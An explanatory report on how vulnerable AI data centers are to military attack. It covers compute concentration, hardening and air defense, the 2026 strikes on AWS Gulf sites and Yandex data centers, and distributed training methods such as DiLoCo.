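Sending checkpoints elsewhere also lets a developer move a run between campuses, somewhat as President Carter's plan would have moved missiles between shelters. Outsiders can see the campuses but can't easily tell which one holds the run. This gives much less protection than the shelter plan, because an attacker could strike five campuses but not 4,600 shelters, and because the new site needs enough idle chips, preferably of the same kind. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, Nvidia's at Colossus 2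 and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Google's at a site called Lake Mariner, so its engineers might have to adapt their software before resuming a run.

### How concentrated AI computing really is

All of this assumes that a few campuses matter a great deal. For the world's total computing, they matter less than their size suggests.

In November 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock of delivered AI chips at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle, which had set the single-site record that June, had 300,000, or 2 percent. A year later Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and it estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That gives a rough share for Colossus 2:

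1,246 megawatts ÷ 15,700 megawatts ≈ 7.9 percent of the tracked sites' power

7.9 percent × 0.46 ≈ 3.7 percent of the world total

The calculation treats megawatts at all sites as equal. Colossus 2 has newer chips than most sites, so its true share is probably a little higher, say 4 percent. The 46 percent is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, which would put Colossus 2 between about 2 and 6 percent.

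The world total is also a rough estimate. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the other tracked sites match that ratio, the 99 together hold about 17 million H100-equivalents, and the world has about 37 million. The sales figures give a similar total, around 40 million, allowing three months between sale and use. So the stock has more than doubled in a year, and the largest site's share has roughly doubled too. Even so, destroying Colossus 2 completely would leave about 96 percent of the world's AI computing untouched. The five largest sites together hold perhaps 13 percent.

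A single country is somewhat more exposed than the world as a whole. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the clusters it studied, and China about 15 percent. If the American share of all AI computing is similar, Colossus 2 accounts for about 5 percent of the American total. Chinese sites are smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

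Ownership of AI computing is far more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A government with authority over those five companies could control most of the world's AI chips by giving orders, but an attacker would have to strike the sites one by one.

Losing a campus would hurt a single developer much more. OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its capacity has since tripled or quadrupled, it now has 5 to 7 million, and Abilene accounts for 15 to 20 percent of that.

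A single training run can take place entirely at one site. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only Colossus 2 and Abilene could have provided a million H100-equivalents in one place in late November 2026. A company that needed 750,000 could also have used New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio or Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. A developer that lost its campus could accept a smaller site and a longer run, but it would have few sites to choose from, and other companies' work already fills them.

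What counts as "one place" varies, however. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis groups Google's campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, into clusters and ranks those first. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that New Carlisle belongs to a larger Amazon project that spreads a million chips across three states. Epoch AI calculates that a developer could spread one enormous training run over 23 sites for less than 1 percent extra in construction costs, though it expects companies to prefer big single campuses for as long as they can get the power. If that is right, companies concentrate training mostly for convenience, and one that feared attack could spread some of it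 out.

### Concrete, burial and air defense

Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), points out that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argue that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, military planners will have to think about sabotage, cyberattacks and missiles. They add that sites inside the United States or China already have some protection, since only a very aggressive enemy would strike there.

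Neither article estimates the cost of protection, but Epoch AI puts construction at about $12 billion per gigawatt. If stronger walls and roofs added a tenth to that, they would cost $1.2 billion, or about 3 percent of the total price of a gigawatt campus. Modest hardening against small weapons therefore looks affordable. Hardening a campus like a missile silo would be a much larger job, because a silo encloses one missile and New Carlisle already has 18 large buildings.

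Burying a campus would protect its chips, but an attack could still stop the computing, because the equipment that releases a gigawatt of heat has to sit in the open air. An underground campus might therefore shut down in an attack and restart months later, once its owner had replaced the coolers. Saving the servers would have some value, since they are most of the cost. But burial would add construction time as well as expense, and time is these companies' scarcest resource. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a developer that spent an extra year digging would open well behind its rivals.

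A government can add air defense after a campus is built. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, about 2 percent of the value of Colossus 2. One for each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost about $100 billion, not counting crews, and armies have other uses for the batteries. Synchronous training also makes a campus harder to defend than a field of missile silos. Defenses that stopped nine out of ten incoming weapons would save most of the silos, but the one weapon that got through could still halt a training run.

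An owner can also build somewhere safer. Stargate UAE, a campus planned for the United Arab Emirates, was originally meant to cover ten square miles. Iran has threatened it by name, and insuring such sites in the region now costs more. By September 2026, the project was reportedly under review.

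## The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026

Iran's threat against Stargate UAE was credible because Iranian drones had already hit data centers in the same country. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American forces. Over the next two days, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to other organizations. In Bahrain, a drone strike near a third AWS data center damaged it. According to The Stack, the strikes appear to be the first physical attack on a data center owned by a giant cloud company.

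Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

### From one failure to three

At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on March 1, "objects" hit the first Emirati site and started a fire, according to AWS's public status log. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators, while they put the fire out. AWS told customers that recovery would take several hours, and it rerouted most traffic to its other sites in the country.

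This worked, but so many customers wanted replacement machines that some had to wait or choose a different type. For several hours, many also had trouble moving network addresses from failed machines to working ones. Customers already running their applications at more than one site carried on as before.

At 9:56 the next morning, Dubai time, AWS reported trouble in Bahrain, according to the outage tracker IsDown (2026). Three minutes later AWS reported new trouble in the UAE, where a second site had lost power. AWS did not attribute the damage to drones until early on March 3, almost 36 hours after its first notice. The strikes had damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

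w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) counted at least 25 AWS services disrupted that day and at least 34 running badly. They included the rented computers (EC2), the main file storage service (S3) and a widely used database (DynamoDB). Many other services depend on S3 and DynamoDB, so they failed too. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app stopped working, which the bank blamed on a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

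### Why losing two zones was too much

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region are within about 100 kilometers of each other, close enough to copy data between them within a few milliseconds. The drones hit two of the Emirati region's three zones.

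The design is meant to stop any one accident from disabling several zones. AWS lists power and water failures, cut cables, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not military attack. The zones don't share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS updates their software at different times.

A made-up figure shows how much depends on the zones failing independently. Suppose each of the three has a one in a thousand chance of being out of action on any given day. There are three possible pairs of zones, so the chance that two are out on the same day is:

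3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003, or about one day in 900 years

This calculation is useless against an enemy, because a single decision can bring down both zones. Once the first has been hit, the chance of losing the second is the enemy's chance of getting another drone through, rather than one in a thousand.

AWS built S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first zone went dark. When the second failed, attempts to store and retrieve files failed at high rates. A simple way to build such a service is to divide each file among three zones so that any two hold enough to reconstruct it, but a single undamaged zone does not. Consistent with this design, engineers had adapted the software by March 3 so that customers could store and retrieve new files, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged sites.

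The two Emirati zones failed about 17 hours apart, according to the AWS log, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the strikes simultaneous. The attacker didn't need precise timing, since it only had to disable the second zone before AWS repaired the first.

On March 1, AWS expected the repair to take hours. On March 2 it expected the repair to take at least a day, and on April 30 several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore the resources and data held only in the first zone.

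### Which customers recovered

AWS's *Zonal services* explains that an EC2 computer and the disks attached to it sit in one zone, which the customer chooses. Customers who kept their only copy of something in the first zone have therefore lost it. Those in the other two zones may still get their data back, because AWS was still working on both in September. By then AWS also counted the third zone as affected, though it had kept running in March, and the notice gives no reason for this.

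Spreading work across the Emirati zones protected customers for about 17 hours. After that, they needed a copy outside those zones.

Customers in Bahrain had more time. The March strike damaged one zone, and AWS began advising customers to leave. Most had left before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable, according to the notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. On July 21, while AWS was still trying to recover what remained, Iran attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain again, this time with missiles, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). In September AWS said it had exhausted every option for restoring the data. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) points out that the final loss is greater in Bahrain, where it covers the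 entire region, than in the UAE, where it covers one zone of three.

AWS says most customers have resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, but it does not say how many have not.

A backup can be far enough away to escape a fire or a flood but still be within reach of a war, as happened to the software company Kong. By the morning of March 3 it had moved its Middle East service to another region in the Middle East, and almost everything was working again, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). On April 2 Kong declared an indefinite outage and encouraged its customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

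Customers who recovered had a copy of their data outside the damaged area and computers to process it. Waiting until after an attack to copy the data was risky, because the tools for getting it out had also failed, and AWS spent part of the first days restoring them. Some customers may also have been legally required to keep their data in the country, which would have ruled out a copy in Europe.

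Finding computers was easier, because AWS has more than 100 availability zones around the world and the March strikes disabled three. Zones differ in size, but the company probably lost a few percent of its capacity at most, and its other regions evidently had room for most of the displaced work.

### What is known about AI at these sites

CNN calls the damaged buildings AI data centers, but there is little public evidence of how much AI work was done there. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati region in 2022, before the rush to build giant AI campuses. According to the Modern War Institute article by Vogt and Kollars, a rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can need more than 100, along with much more cooling. Owners are converting many older data centers to hold both, so the Gulf sites may well have had some AI chips.

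The data centers offered AI services. The list of affected services in the Emirati region includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to finished models from Anthropic and other developers, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own models. AWS gave both the same severity rating as its storage and database services, and both still had that rating in November. AWS hasn't published how many people used them there or what hardware they ran on.

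None of the notices mentions an interrupted training run, and no developer is known to have been training a frontier model at any of the three sites. The strikes are therefore evidence about inference and ordinary cloud computing, but only indirect evidence about training.

The evidence from March may make even inference look easier to move than it is. A company serving a model from the UAE could easily have kept a copy of the weights in Europe, but it would also have needed free AI chips there, which are harder to find than ordinary servers. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce inference capacity is. Customers moving a database in March had less of this problem, or none.

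### The Gulf campuses after the strikes

About a month after the March strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies to be legitimate targets. The United States attacked a data center in Iran. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centers in the region that one side or the other had attacked. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

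The Gulf states had planned to build much larger sites. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the AI capacity planned in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. The largest project is the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026.

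In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Two people confirmed the location, which had not been public before, to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Keeping the address secret had thus given the project little protection, even before most of it was built. Iran had not carried out the threat when Help Net Security published *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

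Emirati officials began to reconsider the campus soon after the March strikes. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at the planned site, with changes to protect it from air attack. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. They may put some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains.

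All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan is to final or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

An adviser to data center operators in the region said local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were pressing ahead and others were waiting (The Nightly, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, 2026). But some insurers won't take on certain risks at all, an insurance broker told CNN. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) disagrees with people in Washington who want to move AI work out of the Gulf.

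How much the Emirati revision would help depends on what the campus is for. If the first gigawatt stayed in one place and the other four went to eight 500-megawatt sites, losing one of the smaller sites would remove a tenth of the total capacity, and the others could keep answering users' questions. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That is mostly inference, which suits a network of separate sites much better than synchronous training does.

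The sites would also still be in one small country, within range of the same missiles. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), at full size they could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. An attack on the power system might therefore affect several at once. A backup abroad would avoid both problems, as it did for AWS customers in March, but the UAE wants this computing capacity at home.

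## The strikes on Yandex's data centers in October 2026

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers in Russia that held training hardware as well as ordinary servers, so these strikes are better evidence about training than the Gulf strikes are. Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxis, food delivery, payments, a cloud service and a voice assistant called Alisa. It also trains its own language models, partly on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at the first site the drones hit, and Galushkin was at the last.

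### Three sites in four days

Drones first hit the data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. They started a fire, and the whole data center stopped working. The next night, drones hit Yandex's largest data center, in Kaluga, and knocked out several of its modules. On the night of October 10–11, they hit the data center in Vladimir, which also stopped working, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

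Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The Russian army had hit one in Kyiv in late September, according to The Moscow Times' *Атаки дронов на дата-центры «Яндекса» вызвали сбои в работе Алисы* (2026). Ukraine then attacked other companies' sites. On October 14 it struck a data center and AI hub in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and four days later it struck a site in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Sberbank site as still under construction, so that strike may have delayed future computing without interrupting any already under way.

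Yandex had prepared for something like this, but on a smaller scale. It had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Suppose the six sites had shared the work equally:

Lose one of six: 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, so each survivor takes on 20 percent more work

Lose three of six: 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so each survivor takes on twice as much

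A company can keep 20 percent of its machines idle without great expense, but keeping half of them idle is much more expensive. The real sites differ in size, and part of Kaluga kept running, so the true burden could have been higher or lower. Sources also disagree about how many sites there were. The Moscow Times counts only five: four in Russia and one in Finland that has no electricity because of sanctions. If that count is right, the drones hit three of the four working sites.

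The effects spread beyond Yandex because many other organizations rent its computers. Banks, the state railway, news sites and St. Petersburg's airport had trouble with their websites or apps. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis. Some diabetics lost access to online services that track their blood sugar, and some customers of Yandex's payment service found their money frozen, though Yandex told them it was safe.

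Yandex arranged for its cloud customers to move quickly to three Russian competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud. VK Cloud belongs to the same group as VKontakte, whose St. Petersburg site Ukraine hit nine days later. It's unclear whether that attack affected any of the customers who had just moved.

### How Alisa came back

Alisa answers questions on phones and Yandex's smart speakers, so its AI work is inference. The service degraded first and may never have failed completely. On October 9 the Alisa team warned that speakers might be slow to answer and that some smart-home functions might be unreliable.

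Recovery took days for some functions and weeks for others. By October 11 Yandex had announced that access to its assistant, Alisa, was restored, but on October 22 the Associated Press still listed Alisa and other Russian AI chatbots among the services with lasting disruptions. *Яндекс продолжает восстанавливать сервисы* (Sergeeva, undated) describes access to Alisa as almost completely restored, with some speaker functions still limited. On October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex (2026) told investors that the main functions of all its services were available again and engineers were still working on the rest.

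Yandex managed this mainly because it had other sites where it could run its systems. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the company quickly moved its key systems to reserve sites it had prepared in advance, and that the ministry helped it find more (ServerNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*, 2026). Yandex told investors that it didn't plan to raise its capital spending this year because it had already paid for reserve capacity and equipment. Its company-wide capital spending was 115 billion rubles, or about $1.4 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

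Neither Yandex nor the minister has said how many AI chips the reserve sites had, or how much of Alisa ran on them. But none of the three supercomputers was back in operation on October 26, and Alisa's main functions were available three days later, so Yandex must have been running most or all of the assistant on other hardware. The supercomputers had also done some work for Yandex's services, so losing them probably reduced inference capacity as well as training capacity.

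This is the pattern one would expect if inference is easy to move. Yandex evidently had a surviving copy of the weights. But besides running a language model, Alisa has to recognize speech, look up the user's account and send commands to light bulbs, and each of those jobs depends on other software and databases. The speaker functions were among the last to return, which suggests that the parts around the model may have been harder to restore than the model.

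Stored data mostly survived too. On November 10 Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The remaining 2.84 percent cannot be recovered, because the equipment holding it was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who used Yandex's backup service lost nothing. Customers previously had to turn backups on themselves, but Yandex now enables them by default for new virtual machines, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yandex, bulut hizmetindeki verilerin yüzde 97'sine erişimi yeniden sağladı*. For Disk, Yandex's consumer file storage service, the share of data restored had reached 99.99 percent by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

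### The dispute over the supercomputers

For more than two weeks, Yandex said nothing about the machines it uses to train AI. During that time, T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, interviewed four computing specialists, who were all convinced that the company's computing capacity was seriously damaged. Their reasoning appears in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

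Yandex cools its data centers with fans that draw in outdoor air, filter it and blow it past the servers, instead of chilling the air inside. This saves energy, but in a fire the fans can also bring in smoke. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can cause short circuits. Combustion products can also corrode the metal. Smoke could therefore badly damage a supercomputer even if the flames never reached it.

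Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer of 2026. The specialists thought this would protect components better, but they doubted that Yandex had installed it everywhere. They expected cleaning to take months. Replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, since Russia can't buy them openly. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* estimates that restoring the buildings and other equipment will take months, with replacement equipment taking up to half a year to arrive.

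On October 26 Yandex denied that any of its three supercomputers had been damaged. It said it had already removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they would continue to serve its products and train its language models. An English version of the statement in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) includes the phrase "Once brought back online", so the supercomputers weren't running at the time.

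Neither side's account is easy to check. The specialists relied on what they knew about the cooling, without having seen the machines. Yandex had seen them, but as a listed company in a country at war, it had reasons to reassure investors and to avoid conceding a success to Ukraine.

The lost cloud data shows that at least some equipment in the data centers suffered what Yandex called critical damage. But that equipment stored customers' files, and it may have been in a different hall from the supercomputers or at a different site. Yandex was still assessing the consequences of the attacks when it issued its statement to investors on October 29. Corrosion is also slow, so a server that passes inspection in October could still fail in the spring.

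Yandex's claim that the servers were "undamaged" is plausible, because a company would be unlikely to move hundreds of ruined servers to a new building and install them. But some of the boards may have needed cleaning or replacing, and Yandex could have been counting machines that mostly worked as undamaged.

The clearest evidence that Yandex's supercomputers were undamaged would be that they were running again. On October 26, Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that they would start work soon, but Yandex gave no date. By early December, Yandex had announced that it had recovered nearly all of its users' files, but it apparently still hadn't announced that the supercomputers were running again.

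Even if Yandex's account is accurate, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov did no training for at least 18 days, and Galushkin did none for at least 15. Yandex lost little more than time if it had copies of its checkpoints elsewhere, but it hasn't disclosed where it kept them or whether the strikes interrupted a training run.

### Three machines from 2020 and 2021

These supercomputers are older as well as smaller than Colossus 2. Yandex switched them on in 2020 and 2021, and they use Nvidia's A100, a chip two generations behind those in the newest American campuses. In 2021 Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers. By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st, with Galushkin at 134th and Lyapunov at 161st.

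The Top500 ranks machines by Linpack, a test in which they solve a huge set of equations. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) gives the three scores in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second for this kind of arithmetic, which gives a rough count of the chips:

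21.53 + 16.02 + 12.81 ≈ 50.4 petaflops

50.4 quadrillion ÷ 19.5 trillion ≈ 2,600 chips, if every chip ran at its full rating

Real machines fall short of the rating. If these reached 60 to 80 percent of it, they contain roughly 3,200 to 4,300 chips. An H100 does about three times as much AI work as an A100, so the three machines together equal perhaps 1,000 to 1,400 H100s. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much computing power.

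That doesn't make them useless for training. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per weight per token, counting only the weights each token actually passes through. For DeepSeek-V3:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 trillion trillion operations

The 3,700 A100s in Yandex's three machines could together have trained a very good model by the standards of late 2024 in a little over 100 days, if each chip sustained 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of its rating for AI arithmetic. But a source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the machines are independent, not parts of one larger cluster. Chervonenkis, one of the three, would need about eight months to train such a model on its own.

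These are the chips Yandex has disclosed, and it may also train on others. It was fitting liquid cooling to its most heavily loaded racks in 2026, so it probably had some newer hardware.

Opinions about the consequences for Russian AI vary accordingly. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind. T-invariant warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan by November. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China by one Russian university's estimate. But he thinks the strikes will set Russia back further, since it can't easily replace the A100s. The size of the setback depends on whether the machines still work after exposure to soot. If they do, Yandex has lost weeks or months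 of training on them. Otherwise, it may have lost the use of them for years.

### Can training hardware move?

On October 16 Martin contrasted data centers, which can't be moved when someone threatens them, with the B-1 bombers that the United States had just moved out of Britain. Ten days later Yandex announced that it had moved its supercomputers.

Martin is right that a data center's walls, substation and coolers cannot be moved. But the servers, which make up most of the cost of a modern AI campus, can be trucked out of a training site if there is another site to house them.

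Yandex could find one because its machines are small. At eight chips to a server, 3,200 to 4,300 A100s fill about 400 to 540 servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so if Yandex's are similar:

400 × 6.5 kilowatts ≈ 2.6 megawatts

540 × 6.5 kilowatts ≈ 3.5 megawatts

Cooling adds somewhat to the power Yandex's machines need, but many ordinary data centers could spare that much. The owner of OpenAI's 824-megawatt campus in Abilene could load its servers onto trucks, but would then need a site with about 250 times as much power and cooling as Yandex's machines use. It looks far easier for a frontier developer to move the checkpoint to whatever hardware is available than to move the servers.

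Small machines are also easier to hide. Yandex hasn't published the new locations, and a three-megawatt cluster inside someone else's data center would probably not be noticeable from above. An attacker would have to learn about it some other way, such as from a leak or an intercepted message.

Yandex also plans to put its three supercomputers, which it describes as self-contained clusters, at different sites (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Before the strikes, two of them shared a building, so one night's attack stopped both. Since each can train a model without the others, Yandex loses very little by separating them, and an attacker has one more site to hit.

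Yandex moved its supercomputers after the drones had struck, whereas a missile truck moves before the warhead arrives. Eighteen days after the first strike, the machines still couldn't do any work. Suppose a move takes a month and a training run needs four months of computing. One move makes the run a quarter longer, and an enemy who found the machines again each month could stop it from ever finishing without destroying any chips. Moving is better understood as a form of repair. It was worth doing because sanctions keep Yandex from buying replacement chips, while an American company might have replaced the same hardware with something newer.

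### Keeping data abroad or at home

Ukraine, whose infrastructure has been under attack for longer, keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. According to the Associated Press, this has helped limit the damage from Russian strikes. But the Russian attacks that preceded the strikes on Yandex still interrupted internet service and television broadcasts, which depend on equipment inside Ukraine no matter where the data is stored.

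Russia's digital sovereignty policy, by contrast, requires companies to store data at home so that no foreign government can read it or cut it off. As a result, everything Yandex needed to recover was within range of the same drones, including its backups, the competitors that took in its customers and, presumably, the reserve sites. Yandex told investors that it now wants to make its infrastructure more distributed. If it has to do that inside Russia, it can protect itself against losing three sites in a week, but less well against a campaign lasting months.

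Changing the rule might not help much. Yandex could easily keep a copy of Alisa's weights in another country, but to answer Russians' questions from there, it would need AI chips and would have to send the questions, and probably some account data, across the border. It would also need a reliable host country. Its data center in Finland was outside the range of this war but was still disconnected because of sanctions. Ukraine can store its data in neighboring countries because they support it. Among Russia's friendly neighbors, Kazakhstan might have the most to offer Yandex, if T-invariant is right about its growing computing power, but if its chips are American, export rules would probably keep Yandex from using them.

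## Splitting one training run across distant data centers

Yandex's three supercomputers train separately, but frontier developers want more chips for one model than most single sites can hold, so some have begun to train a single model across connected sites in different cities. A strike on one city would then leave most of the chips intact. In synchronous training, however, the sites have to wait for one another, so the surviving chips would also stop until the operators rearranged the run. Splitting a run therefore makes it more survivable if its sites can keep training without waiting for one another.

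### Campuses that already work together

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, across multiple sites, but wouldn't say how many. Nvidia has since tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber and presents the linked campuses as working on a single job. The company chose a distant second site because of land and power, and doesn't mention protection from attack.

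Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also lets the company allocate different kinds of work among the sites, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The announcement doesn't name any model that the two campuses trained together, so outsiders can't tell how often they work on the same job.

Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, has 27 data centers on six campuses, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Five campuses are within 6 kilometers of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away. Meta plans to link other campuses up to 2,000 kilometers apart. Suppliers expect more such links because power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond one data center. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, names Google, Cisco and Marvell among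 the companies working on the connections.

Experts disagree about whether pre-training can stay synchronous over such distances. Kan and colleagues expect pre-training to stay within one region while reinforcement learning spreads around the world. They point out that the speed of light in fiber means a signal takes at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometers away, compared with 1 to 10 microseconds within one section of a data center. Epoch AI thinks this delay is harmless if the sites combine their gradients only once every few seconds, and it has designed a very large training run to show this.

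### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much power as the computing equipment at Colossus 2. Epoch AI spreads it across 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The model has 72 trillion weights, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete an update about every 4.8 seconds.

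72 trillion entries × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 quadrillion bits per update

1.15 quadrillion bits ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds to send

4,800 kilometers × 5 microseconds per kilometer ≈ 0.02 seconds of travel

Even if the chips did nothing else during those 0.2 seconds or so, the run would take less than 5 percent longer. Each link has to carry 30 times as much data as a big transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million ($290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches). Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, excluding chips.

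Money and distance are therefore not serious obstacles. The design's main weakness against attack is that it uses ordinary synchronous training, so disabling any one of the 23 sites stops the run. The stop could be brief, because the operators could restart from a checkpoint on the remaining sites. Even losing the largest site, at 779 megawatts, would remove only about 8 percent of the computing capacity. But an attacker who struck again after each restart could keep interrupting the run without ever destroying much of its computing capacity.

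### Training apart and averaging the results

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the waiting. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

All the sites begin a round with the same weights. Each then trains on its own portion of the text for several hundred steps without exchanging anything, so the copies drift apart. At the end of the round, each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin the next round from the result. For M sites, where θ stands for the weights and Δ for the average difference:

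Δ = (1 ÷ M) × the sum over all sites of (θ at the start of the round − θ at that site now)

new shared θ = OuterOpt(θ at the start of the round, Δ)

OuterOpt, the outer update, is the rule for applying the average. Suppose a weight starts the round at 1.00 and finishes at 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at another, an average difference of 0.15. The simplest rule subtracts that from 1.00 to get 0.85, which is the average of the two sites' weights. That rule worked poorly in the experiments. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls a little further.

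The first experiments used small models, with 60 to 400 million weights. In the main one, eight groups of chips exchanged results every 500 steps. The model trained with DiLoCo had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of computing. Synchronous training with eight times as many updates on smaller batches did better, reaching 14.72 from the same amount of text, but it took eight times as long.

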